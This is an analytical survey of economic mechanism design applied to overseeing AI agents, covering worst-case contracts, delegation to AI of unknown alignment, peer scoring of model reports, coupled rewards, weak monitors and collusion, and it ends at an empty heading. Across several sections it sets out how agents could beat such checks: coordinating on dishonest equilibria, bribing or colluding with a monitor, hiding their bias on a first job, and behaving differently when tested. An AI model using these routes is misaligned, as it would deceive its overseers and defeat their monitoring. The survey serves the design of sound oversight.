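If each bidder instead believes that the values match only 45% of the time, it expects to lose 0.1 on the bet and refuses to take part. In a second-price auction, where the higher bidder pays the other's bid, each bidder does best by bidding its true value, whatever it believes about its rival. But the seller collects only about 0.42 on average, so protecting against mistaken beliefs reduces its revenue.

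Robustness to agents' beliefs about each other does not guarantee robustness to unforeseen actions, or vice versa. Paying each of Winter's three agents a bonus of 8 protects the overseer whatever the agents believe about their colleagues, but not if one of them can fake success. Dai and Toikka's team contracts allow for actions that the overseer has not foreseen, but they assume that the agents all know what their colleagues can do. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents from different vendors. Schemes that reward agents for predicting each other's reports depend even more heavily on agents' beliefs.

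### Whether worst-case design is too pessimistic

Carroll's result still holds when the overseer can rule out some extreme possibilities, which is his reply to critics who say that worst-case design prepares for absurd ones. In his basic model, the agent might be able to produce a large output at no cost, but the result survives if the overseer knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. The guarantee is also the same if the overseer allows for only one hidden action, as long as that action could be anything. The result fails if the overseer is sure that any hidden action closely resembles the ones it knows.

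A more serious objection is that the overseer ignores how likely the worst case is. In the first example, raising the agent's share from 25% to 50% lowers the overseer's payoff by 25 if the agent takes the known action and raises it by 25 in the worst case. An overseer choosing between these two shares should therefore pay the larger one only if it thinks the worst case is more likely than not. If it gives both cases equal weight, it does better with a share of about 35%, which yields 65 if the agent takes the known action and 18.6 in the worst case. The objection is stronger when serious damage is possible, because a strict worst-case rule would then reject a very useful agent over a remote chance of disaster.

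Defenders of worst-case design reply that an overseer cannot assign a sensible probability to an action it has not imagined. Carroll also suggests a looser reading, in which people who cannot fully write down or solve their decision problem settle for a contract that does reasonably well across many rough models of it. On this reading, the guarantee is a useful check on a contract chosen for other reasons. An overseer may still prefer a 25% share, for example, but it should know that this contract's guarantee is zero.

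For AI agents, the reply seems stronger for some unforeseen actions than for others. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so it tends to find easy shortcuts if they exist. An overseer should expect some of these, and planning for them is not too pessimistic. The probability of deliberate sabotage, however, depends on the agent's goals, and the overseer may have some evidence about those. In that case, weighing good and bad cases makes more sense than considering only the worst.

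### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) apply this kind of weighing to an AI that may be aligned with the overseer or working against it. Their example is an AI that decides which patients to treat. More information about the patients helps an aligned AI choose those who will benefit and a misaligned one choose those who will be harmed. In the June 2026 version, the overseer can fix the proportion of each group that the AI treats and limit what the AI can learn about individuals. The overseer does not try to change the AI's behaviour with rewards.

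The model also fits an agent that decides which of 100 proposed changes to install in a piece of software. Suppose the firm would gain 1 from each of 40 changes and lose 1 from each of the other 60, but cannot tell which are which. Without the agent, the firm's best choice is to install none. If it gives the agent full information and a quota of 40, the firm could gain 40 if the agent is aligned and lose 40 if it is misaligned. Fudenberg and Liang show that with unrestricted information, every possible gain over acting without the agent comes with an equal possible loss.

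Limiting the agent's information improves this ratio. Suppose the firm withholds enough detail that no change can look less than 20% likely to help. At best, the agent can then identify 25 changes that are certain to help, while the other 75 each have a 20% chance of helping. With a quota of 25, an aligned agent gains the firm up to 25. At worst, a misaligned agent installs 25 changes of which 5 help and 20 do harm, for a net loss of 15. The restricted policy is the best of the three if the overseer gives the good case a weight between 37.5% and 62.5%. Below that range, the overseer should not use the agent, and above it, the overseer should provide full information.

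Fudenberg and Liang find that when most changes would do harm, the restriction should apply only to evidence of harm, and the overseer should never limit how conclusively the information can show that a change will help. When most changes would help, the advice is reversed. In practice, it may be hard to hide one kind of evidence without hiding the other, since the same test result can be evidence of both.

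They also find that a cautious overseer should use the agent first in cases where the overseer is least sure what to do. By restricting information tightly enough, the firm can bring the ratio of possible gain to possible loss close to 5 to 1 when 40% of changes help, but only to 1.25 to 1 when 10% do. In the second case, installing nothing is already nearly right, so the agent can add little. As the overseer accepts more risk, it should also use the agent in cases where the overseer is surer of the answer.

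Fudenberg and Liang describe a related model by Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in which an informed AI gives advice that is truthful with a known probability and otherwise misaligned. The decision-maker again weighs the best case against the worst, but chooses how to respond to the advice instead of limiting the AI's information. Assuming that the probability is known is a strong assumption, because an AI that behaves well when it expects a test may behave differently in use.

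*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion without assuming the worst case. It finds that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI only if their values match almost perfectly and the person trusts the AI's beliefs completely. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be reasonable even when their values differ moderately, because the AI's greater knowledge may make up for the difference.

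## Using one agent's reports and actions to discipline another

An overseer relying on a single AI of unknown alignment can limit what the AI knows and does. With a second agent, the overseer can also use each agent's reports or actions to correct the other. Bergemann and colleagues analyse three ways to do this: rewarding each agent's report by how well it predicts the other's, tying each agent's reward to the gap between their actions, and letting a weaker agent set a stronger one's permissions and rewards.

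### Scoring reports against each other

Suppose two agents test each new software release, and the firm cannot check for itself whether a release is sound. Half of all releases are sound. When a release is sound, both agents' tests pass. When it is flawed, only one agent's tests fail, and it is equally likely to be either agent. Each agent then installs the release on its own server or holds it back. The firm gets 1 if both install a sound release or both hold back a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. Each agent gains 1 by installing a release, sound or not, perhaps because training rewarded it for finishing tasks.

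This is a concrete version of an example from Bergemann and colleagues. Call an agent type H if its tests passed and type L if they failed. An L agent knows that the release is flawed and that the other agent is type H. An H agent thinks the other agent is H with probability 2/3 and L with probability 1/3. If the firm simply asked for the results, an L agent would claim to be H so that it could install the release. Peer scoring removes this temptation as follows:

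1. Each agent reports H or L.
2. If both report H, the firm tells both to install the release. Otherwise it tells both to hold back. It blocks any other action.
3. Each agent gets a reward of Λ × (2P − S) − U. P is the probability that an agent of the reported type would give to the other agent's actual report. S is the sum of the squares of that type's two probabilities. U is what the reported type gains from the action itself, and Λ sets the size of the score.

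Subtracting U cancels the agent's gain from installing, so only the score matters to it. With Λ = 1, the scores are:

| Agent's report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An L agent gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types gain 2/9 by being honest, and the firm gets its maximum payoff of 1.

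Bergemann and colleagues prove that an overseer can use this rule to make agents carry out any plan they can perform, as long as different types hold different beliefs about the other agents. Honesty raises the score by the sum of the squared differences between two types' beliefs, which here is (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9. If types also differ in what they want, a lie may bring a gain that U does not cancel. Λ must then be at least the largest such gain divided by the smallest advantage of honesty. In the example, a gain of 1 requires a Λ of at least 4.5.

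Economists have known since the 1980s that an overseer can exploit what agents know about each other. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) gave conditions under which a seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The seller attaches lotteries to the bids, much like the side bet in Carroll's auction example. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed a form of peer scoring called peer prediction, which works even if nobody ever learns the truth. Bergemann and colleagues use the same idea to control what agents do as well as what they report.

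### Similar beliefs and large rewards

Peer scoring cannot work if every type holds the same beliefs. This would happen if the two agents tested unrelated parts of the software, because neither could use its own result to predict the other's. One of the methods in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, had this problem. It tried to elicit honest grades through peer prediction, but it scored each grader against a quantity that was independent of the grader's own information. A grader could do at least as well by always giving the same grade, and the method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

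Agents with different aims may also hold the same beliefs. Suppose one H agent wants to install everything and another wants to sabotage the firm, and each thinks its colleague is H with probability 2/3. The overseer cannot tell them apart by their scores. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, find that Crémer and McLean's result depends on the range of beliefs the designer regards as possible and on whether an agent's beliefs about others always reveal its own preferences. This is a serious limitation for an overseer that wants to learn about alignment. It may be less serious with copies of one model, since a copy's own aims are evidence about what the others want.

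If types' beliefs differ only slightly, the rewards have to be very large. If one type thinks its colleague is H with probability 70% and another thinks 69%, honesty adds only 0.0002 to the expected score, so outweighing a gain of 1 from lying requires multiplying the score by Λ = 5,000. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a result by Robert that the seller's scheme fails if bidders are risk-averse or their losses are limited. Training rewards may seem to avoid this problem because they cost nothing to give.

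But larger rewards do not help an agent that learns by trial, because raising Λ magnifies the effect of luck in the other agent's reports along with the advantage of honesty. In the original example, an H agent would need about 8 comparisons between honesty and lying before the average advantage of honesty was as large as its standard error. With beliefs of 70% and 69%, it would need about 8,400. Assuming unlimited rewards is therefore safer for agents that can calculate the value of honesty than for agents that have to learn it by trial.

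The firm must also know what each type believes. In the example, an agent earns more by reporting H than L only if it thinks the other agent is less than 5/6 likely to report H. This threshold lies halfway between the beliefs the firm attributes to the two types, so small errors in the firm's estimates do no harm. But an H agent that was 90% sure the other agent would report H would earn more by reporting L, and the firm would then hold back a release that was probably sound.

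### An equilibrium in which nobody reports honestly

Suppose that agent A always reports H and agent B always reports L, whatever their tests show. Since B always reports L, A gets 1/9 from reporting H and −1 from reporting L. Since A always reports H, B gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, so this is also an equilibrium. The firm holds back every release and gets an average of 0.5, which is half of what it would get if both agents were honest and no more than it could get without any agents.

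Agent B gets 1 here, compared with an average of 2/3 if both agents are honest, while A gets only 1/9. In another equilibrium, both agents ignore their tests and report H with probability 5/6. Each then averages 2/3, the same as with honesty, and the firm again gets 0.5. If testing lowers the agents' payoffs at all, both would prefer this equilibrium to testing and reporting the results.

Other forms of peer prediction have similar equilibria. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) finds that honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays agents most, but for symmetric problems with two possible signals it constructs a scoring rule that makes honesty pay most. The mechanism in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) cannot remove uninformative equilibria, but those equilibria pay nothing to any agent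 except the first. In simulations of learning in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), honesty was much more stable if it paid better than the alternatives, so these changes may help with agents that learn from experience. They still achieve only partial implementation, because other equilibria remain.

The problem is harder when the overseer does not know how the agents' information is related. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in this setting, no mechanism in a large class can reward honesty strictly more than every arrangement in which agents swap the labels, for example by reporting "fail" for every pass and "pass" for every fail.

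The firm can make honesty the only equilibrium if it can sometimes find out whether a release was sound. Suppose it checks slightly more than a fifth of releases, chosen at random after the agents report. For these releases, it applies the same formula to the agents' beliefs about the release instead of their beliefs about each other. An H agent then does better by reporting H even if it is sure the other agent will also report H, which is when lying would be most tempting. An L agent knows that the other agent is type H and therefore expects it to report H, so it does best by reporting L.

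If large rewards cost the firm nothing and agents respond to them, the firm could check far fewer releases, raise the reward for each one it checks, and drop peer scoring. Peer scoring is therefore most useful when an overseer can never check the truth, or when its agents respond poorly to rare but large rewards.

Agents may also agree because they are using the same wrong evidence. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* describes an objection by Gao and colleagues that agents can score higher by coordinating on an unintended signal than by reporting honestly. For example, two testers might disagree about whether a complicated program is sound but always agree about whether it is long. They could then earn higher scores by reporting "fail" for every long program. Copies of one model share many such signals, including their mistakes.

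### Peer scoring of language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer scoring on language models without requiring the overseer to know the models' beliefs. Several participant models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability that participant A would give the answer it gave, first without seeing participant B's answer and then after seeing it. B's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. B scores 1.39 if its answer raises the estimate from 10% to 40%, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%.

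Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score, though one in which the models swap labels can give the same score. If the models' initial beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the population is large and varied enough. For questions with four possible answers and moderate disagreement between models, their formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts to ensure with 95% probability that no model expects to gain more than 0.1 by lying. The experiments used far fewer, so the theorem does not explain why the experiments worked.

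In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to restore its truthfulness using peer scores. Four copies of Llama served as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the scoring process never used the correct answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct judgments of quality from a 7-billion-parameter model.

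Qiu and colleagues make the surprising claim that peer scoring detects deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scoring still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers explain that an able expert can work out most of the answer alone, so a participant's answer has little effect on the expert's prediction. A weak expert relies more on the participant, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more.

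Their more detailed results are less tidy. In one test, they compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher:

| Expert | Participant | Honest copy scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 81% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | 53% |
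| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44% |

The expert was larger than the participant in one of the best results and smaller in the worst. An overseer should therefore test each expert on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, and should not choose one by size alone.

Peer scores were also a weak guide to whether individual answers were correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had 500 million parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct judgments by a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.24, so an overseer that has a capable and trustworthy judge should probably use it instead. Scores averaged over a whole subject were more informative in some subjects. Their correlation with average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

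The method can also fail when many participants deceive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

These experiments are stronger evidence that peer scoring can measure honesty than that it can give agents an incentive to be honest. In most of them, the deceptive models were instructed to lie, and in one they had learned to mislead people during ordinary training. None of the models was optimizing its answers for peer score. The training experiment comes closer, but it used a fixed set of scored answers, so the model could not keep adapting to the scoring rule. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and more capable agents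 might find unintended signals and dishonest equilibria that these models had no incentive to look for.

### Rewards that depend on disagreement

An overseer can also compare agents' actions without asking for reports. Suppose two agents each decide how much computing capacity to reserve for a service. Both know the true need, θ, but agent 1 prefers to reserve 0.2 more than θ and agent 2 prefers to reserve 0.6 less. The overseer wants both to reserve exactly θ, and its loss is the sum of the two squared errors. If each agent reserves the amount it prefers, the loss is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40.

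The overseer sees only the two amounts. It knows neither θ nor the biases, but it does know that agent 2's bias is always −3 times agent 1's. In the coupled rewards that Bergemann and colleagues propose, each agent's reward depends on the difference between the actions, D = a₂ − a₁:

- r₁(D) = 2η ∫ g(s) ds + D²/2
- r₂(D) = −2η ∫ (g(s) + s) ds + D²/2

Both integrals run from 0 to D/η. The function g(s) gives the bias agent 1 must have if the difference between the two biases is s, and η is a small positive number that the overseer chooses.

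In this example, the formulas reduce to ordinary penalties for disagreement. With η = 0.1, r₁ is −2D² and r₂ is −7D². Agent 1 now reserves 0.04 too much and agent 2 reserves 0.04 too little, so the overseer's loss falls to 0.0032.

The unequal weights are essential. If the overseer penalised both agents equally and heavily, they would meet near the average of their biases, about 0.2 below θ, and the loss would be about 0.08. The heavier penalty on agent 2 makes it move further than agent 1, so they meet close to θ.

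The remaining disagreement, D = −0.08, also reveals both biases. Dividing D by η gives their difference, −0.8, and the only pair with this difference that fits the known relationship is 0.2 and −0.6. The rewards correct for these biases automatically, so the agents still act simultaneously and only once.

This equilibrium is unique provided the agents choose separately, which gives coupled rewards one advantage over peer scoring. Bergemann and colleagues prove uniqueness for any known curve on which one bias falls continuously as the other rises and both are zero at the same point. They also show that the loss approaches zero as η does. But if the agents find the equilibrium by adjusting to each other in turn, a very small η slows them down. They need about 4 rounds to cut their distance from the equilibrium to a tenth when η is 0.1, and about 43 when η is 0.01.

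The scheme may fail if the overseer is wrong about how the biases are related. The losses below are for the same penalties of 2 and 7, and for agents that know each other's biases.

| True biases of agents 1 and 2 | Loss without coupling | Loss with coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.0032 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.08 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Under these penalties, the agents converge on a value about (3 × b₁ + b₂)/4 above θ, and this error is zero only if b₂ = −3 × b₁. If both agents have the same bias, as copies of one model probably would, they never disagree, so the penalties have no effect. If only agent 1 is biased, the penalties pull agent 2 towards agent 1's error and increase the overseer's loss.

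An overseer could try to create opposite biases, for example by training one agent to be cautious and the other bold, but it would still have to know how the sizes of the two biases were related. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that biases may not lie on a curve in practice and leave open how best to couple rewards when they don't.

### How much authority to give a weaker monitor

An overseer may trust a weak AI more than a strong one but need the strong one to do the work. In the next model of Bergemann and colleagues, a strong agent sees the true need, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and prefers an action of θ + b. A weak monitor cannot see θ but can see the agent's bias, b, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own, w, so it wants the action to be θ + w. The overseer wants θ and loses the square of any error. It can give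 the monitor one of three levels of authority:

- **Approval.** The monitor either lets the agent act freely or imposes a fixed action of 1/2. It approves if (b − w)² is at most 1/12 + w². The overseer's average loss is b² if the monitor approves and 1/12 if it doesn't.
- **Restriction.** The monitor decides which actions the agent may take. Writing d for b − w, the overseer's average loss is d² − (4/3)|d|³ + 2wd(1 − 2|d|) + w² if d is between −1/2 and 1/2. Outside that range, the monitor leaves the agent no choice, and the loss is 1/12 + w².
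- **Reward.** The monitor sets the agent's reward for each action. By adding −2(b − w)a to the agent's payoff from action a, it can make the agent choose θ + w. The overseer's loss is w².

Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| Monitor's authority | Overseer's loss if the agent's bias is 0.3 | Overseer's loss if the agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.09 | 0 |
| Restriction | 0.063 | 0.0027 |
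| Reward | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the agent's bias is 0.3, the overseer does better if the monitor has more authority. If the monitor can only approve, it lets the agent act freely because it shares part of the agent's bias, although the overseer would lose slightly less from the fixed action (0.083). If it can restrict the agent, it forbids actions above 0.9. If it sets the reward, it removes all of the agent's bias except the part they share.

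When the agent is unbiased, the monitor's authority only does harm. The monitor forbids actions below 0.2 if it can, and if it controls the reward, it trains an accurate agent to aim too high. If an overseer thinks the agent has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise, the overseer should choose approval when p is below about 9%, restriction when p is between 9% and 12%, and reward when p is higher. If the monitor were unbiased, giving it more authority would never hurt.

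Bergemann and colleagues compare all three levels with current practice. Approval resembles schemes in which a trusted model decides whether to use an untrusted model's output or a safe substitute. Restriction resembles systems that limit which tools an agent may call. For reward, they cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which a second model criticised an agent's work before a judge model assigned the training reward. This reduced reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. These comparisons show that overseers can build such systems but don't test Bergemann and colleagues' loss formulas.

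### Making a biased monitor report honestly

The overseer can do better than any of these by letting the monitor choose only from a prepared menu of reward schedules. Each schedule cancels one possible bias of the agent, so choosing a schedule amounts to reporting that bias. If the monitor reports a bias of r, the schedule adds −2ra to the agent's payoff from each action a between 0 and 1. If the monitor is honest, the agent therefore chooses θ.

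A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would prefer to report 0.2 when the agent's bias is 0.3, because the agent would then choose θ + 0.1. To prevent this, Bergemann and colleagues also allow two extreme actions, one far above the normal range and one equally far below it. The high action, A, earns a reward of (A − 1)² − 2Ar, and the low action, 1 − A, earns (A − 1)² − 2(1 − A)r. The schedule prohibits all other actions outside the normal range. With these rewards, the agent prefers the high action exactly when its uncancelled bias makes it want to go above 1, and the low action exactly when that bias makes it want to go below 0. Neither happens if the monitor has reported the true bias.

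Suppose the extreme actions are 1.6 and −0.6. If the monitor reports 0.2 instead of the true bias, 0.3, it gets the action it wants when θ is below 0.9, but the agent takes the extreme action 1.6 when θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it reports honestly, so it reports the true bias and the overseer loses nothing.

The overseer needs to know only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias, not the exact bias. A larger limit requires more extreme actions. A must be above 1.56 if the bias is at most 0.1 in either direction, and above 2.62 if it is at most 0.5.

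This guarantee depends on the monitor reading the agent's bias without error. Suppose the monitor reports its best estimate, which is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. In one case in 20, the agent will then take an extreme action that misses θ by at least 0.6. The overseer's average loss under the menu is 0.022, which is worse than the 0.0125 under the simpler scheme of letting the monitor set the reward. Errors of this size seem likely if the monitor has to infer the agent's bias from written reasoning.

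The extreme actions must also be real possibilities that the monitor dislikes. An overseer following the earlier advice to limit the damage an agent can do would normally remove such actions, but here it has to leave them available and reward the agent for taking them in some circumstances. This might be acceptable for choices such as how much computing capacity to reserve, where an extreme mistake wastes money, but it would be much harder to justify for an agent that controls a power grid.

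### When the agents work together again

In all three mechanisms, the overseer sets the rules once and the agents act once. Bergemann and colleagues note that a single action in their model can stand for a long series of steps, so the theory still applies to agents that carry out complex tasks. But they point out that an overseer may change the rules after seeing what the agents have done, which their models do not cover.

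With coupled rewards, the overseer knows both agents' biases after the first job and could correct each agent separately from then on. An agent that expects this may act differently on the first job to hide its bias. With η = 0.1, agent 2 can halve the biases that the overseer infers by reserving just 0.04 more than it otherwise would. A smaller η reduces the overseer's loss on the first job but makes this deception easier. The overseer could promise not to use what it learns, but the agents would have to believe the promise.

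## Side agreements between agents

Most of the mechanisms described so far only ensure that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Agents that can agree on a joint plan, and hold each other to it, may still gain by changing their behaviour together. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, point out that applying the revelation principle to groups assumes either that the agents cannot enforce agreements with each other or that the overseer can prevent such agreements at no cost.

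The two testers whose scores depend on how well their reports predict each other can both gain by colluding. If both always report H, meaning that their tests passed, each scores 7/9 on every release, compared with an average of 2/3 if both are honest. The firm then installs every release, sound or not, and its average payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. A tester that reported L while the other kept reporting H would score 1, so the plan is not an equilibrium and lasts only if something stops the testers from breaking it. A bad equilibrium, such as universal shirking under Winter's low bonuses, needs no enforcement because no agent gains by departing from it alone.

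Making the scores larger does not help the firm, because it increases by the same proportion each agent's reward for breaking the agreement and its reward for keeping it.

### Bribing a monitor

Much of the economic theory of collusion goes back to Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in 1986. In one of its examples, a worker makes parts, and a supervisor checks a sample for faults and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the supervisor, the owner can simply pay the supervisor a flat wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the report.

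But if the supervisor and the worker can secretly pay each other, even a small bribe will change the report of a supervisor on a flat wage. Tirole finds that the supervisor becomes useless if the owner sees only that the parts have arrived, because the pair will send whichever report brings in the most money and split it. If the owner can later observe some sign of the parts' true quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that sign and recover part of the loss.

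A bribe may also lose value on its way to the monitor. Suppose a firm pays an agent enough for a hard job, but a monitor sometimes finds proof that the job was easy. If the monitor reports this, the firm pays the agent 10 less, so the agent would give up to 10 for silence. But the agent can only pay in favours, which are worth 60% as much to the monitor as they cost the agent. The largest bribe is therefore worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 to the monitor, so the firm must offer the monitor at least 6 for each proof it reports. In general, the reward for reporting must be at least the agent's gain from silence multiplied by the share of the bribe's value that reaches the monitor.

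These rewards cost the firm an average of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 per job. The monitor's reports save the firm 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the monitor is worth 0.8 per job before the firm pays its basic wage, compared with 2 if it could not take bribes. If bribes kept their full value, the reward would have to be 10 and the monitor would be worth nothing to the firm.

An overseer can pay a smaller reward if it lowers the agent's stake. If an easy job paid only 5 less than a hard one, a reward of 3 would be enough. Tirole expects organisations to limit their incentives for this reason and to run on impersonal rules that leave supervisors little discretion. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) finds instead that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion if collusion reduces the organisation's total surplus and the colluding parties have private information.

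The overseer can also make favours harder to exchange, but it is difficult to estimate how much of a favour's value would survive. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes the loss in value to the supervisor's risk aversion and finds that it depends on the stakes, so a figure of 60% for small favours may be wrong for large ones. For AI agents, the share that survives also depends on the monitor's goals. A monitor that values the agent's payoff as much as its own needs no bribe to stay silent, so the firm must offer it the full 10.

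An agent may also bribe the monitor in advance not to check. Suppose checking a job costs the monitor 0.2. With a reward of 6, the monitor expects to gain 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 by checking. The agent expects to lose 2 from a check, so it is willing to offer a bribe of up to 2. A bribe of 2 is worth 1.2 to the monitor, which is more than it expects to gain by checking, so it accepts. To prevent this, the firm must raise the reward to 7. If a check costs only 0.02, a reward of 6.1 is enough. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) find that the overseer can ignore this kind of bribe when monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost.

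### A contract behind the contract

In Tirole's model, one party bribes another to hide what both know. Agents may also collude while keeping secrets from each other. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, study two agents that both benefit from a project, such as a shared facility, but know only their own valuation of it. The overseer decides how large the project should be and what each agent pays. In a 1998 version of Laffont and Martimort's paper, events happen in this order:

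1. Each agent learns how much it values the project.
2. The overseer offers a mechanism, which either agent can veto.
3. An imaginary third party offers the agents a side contract, which specifies what they will report to the overseer and what they will pay each other.
4. If both accept, they tell the third party their valuations and follow its instructions. If either refuses, they report to the overseer separately.

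The third party tries to maximise the agents' combined payoff. It represents the repeated dealings through which real agents build trust in each other. Because it can enforce any agreement, the model gives an upper limit on what collusion can achieve. But the third party doesn't know the agents' valuations, so the side contract must give them a reason to be honest with each other.

Laffont and Martimort prove that the overseer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms under which the agents have no use for a side contract. The argument resembles the proof of the revelation principle. The overseer can build into the mechanism whatever the agents would have achieved with a side contract.

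How much collusion hurts the overseer depends on how the agents' information is related. If their valuations are independent, the overseer can prevent collusion without any loss, as long as it can offer the agents different terms. In Laffont and Martimort's 1997 paper, the overseer had to treat the agents alike, and collusion then mattered. If the valuations are correlated and the agents cannot collude, the overseer can achieve its ideal outcome by making each agent bet on the other's report, as Crémer and McLean showed. Agents that choose both reports together can win these bets whatever they know, so the overseer has to rely on the bets less and accept a less efficient project.

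When correlation is almost perfect, the ideal outcome is attainable again. The overseer can break up the side agreement by cancelling the project whenever the reports differ. This loses almost nothing, because honest reports hardly ever differ.

### Scores that leave nothing to collude over

The firm with two testers can prevent the agreement to report H every time, because their tests never both fail. It replaces the original scores with these:

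| Agent's report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | −1 |
| L | 1 | −4 |

The agents' scores add up to −8 if both report L and to zero otherwise. Honest agents always score zero in total, and no joint plan can raise that total. Each agent also does best by being honest if the other is. An agent whose tests passed expects −1/3 from reporting H and −2/3 from reporting L, while an agent whose tests failed gets 0 from reporting H and 1 from reporting L.

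These scores are collusion-proof but achieve only partial implementation, because it is still an equilibrium for one agent always to report H and the other always to report L. An overseer therefore has to check separately for joint deviations and for bad equilibria.

If both tests could fail on the same release, the scores would penalize honest agents. No scores for two agents could then keep their combined reward constant and make each strictly prefer honesty. With three agents, the firm can do both. It scores A against B and deducts that score from C's reward, scores B against C and deducts from A's, and scores C against A and deducts from B's. The deduction from an agent's reward never depends on its own report, so its incentive to be honest is unchanged. The three rewards always add up to zero, so the agents cannot increase their combined reward by lying.

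*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extends this approach to a large class of problems. It finds that collusion need not reduce the overseer's payoff if the agents are risk-neutral and collude only after accepting the mechanism. With correlated information, the construction generally needs at least three agents. In effect, the overseer sells the project to the agents as a group, so any gain or loss from a joint lie is theirs. If only some agents collude, the mechanism must also protect the others. With the three testers, for example, A and B could agree on reports that raise A's score at C's expense.

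### Agreements made before joining

Side agreements are a greater threat to an overseer when agents can make them before accepting its offer, because the agents can then also agree to refuse it. In the earlier example, two vendors each lose 3 by staying out of the firm's workspace while the other joins. A vendor deciding alone will pay up to 5 for a place worth only 2, because joining also avoids the loss of 3. But if the vendors can agree in advance to stay out together, each gets zero, which is better than paying 5 to gain 2. They will therefore refuse any fee above 2, so the firm can collect at most 4 in total.

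The firm then has to offer the vendors as much as they could get by refusing together, which is more than each could get by refusing alone. It may be able to avoid this by approaching them separately with short deadlines, or by having other vendors ready to replace them. Copies of one model may be hard to divide this way, since they could all refuse the same offer without discussing it.

### Agreements that help the overseer

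Agreements between the vendors can also benefit the firm. In the original version of the workspace example, the firm lost 2 overall because it had to subsidise one vendor to guarantee that both would join. If the vendors can make a binding agreement that both will join, the firm can charge each just under 2 and collect nearly 4.

Agents that do overlapping work may use side agreements to stop each other from shirking. In the example of three agents looking for bugs, the third agent's work adds only 0.125 to the chance of success, so each agent needs a bonus of 8 to cover its cost of 1, for a total of 24. If the agents can see each other's effort and enforce an agreement to work, a total of 8 is enough, because the third agent's work raises the group's expected bonus by 0.125 of the total, which covers the cost of 1.

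Itoh (1993), in *Coalitions, Incentives, and Risk Sharing*, shows that an overseer can benefit from side contracts when agents observe each other's effort. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating Trade Among Agents*, consider agents who can base their side contract only on results that the overseer also sees. These agents cannot discipline each other's effort, and they may use the contract to insure each other against low pay, which weakens the incentives the overseer created. A firm whose agents can read each other's work logs therefore has more reason to tolerate side agreements than one whose agents see only the final result.

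### Coupled rewards and joint planning

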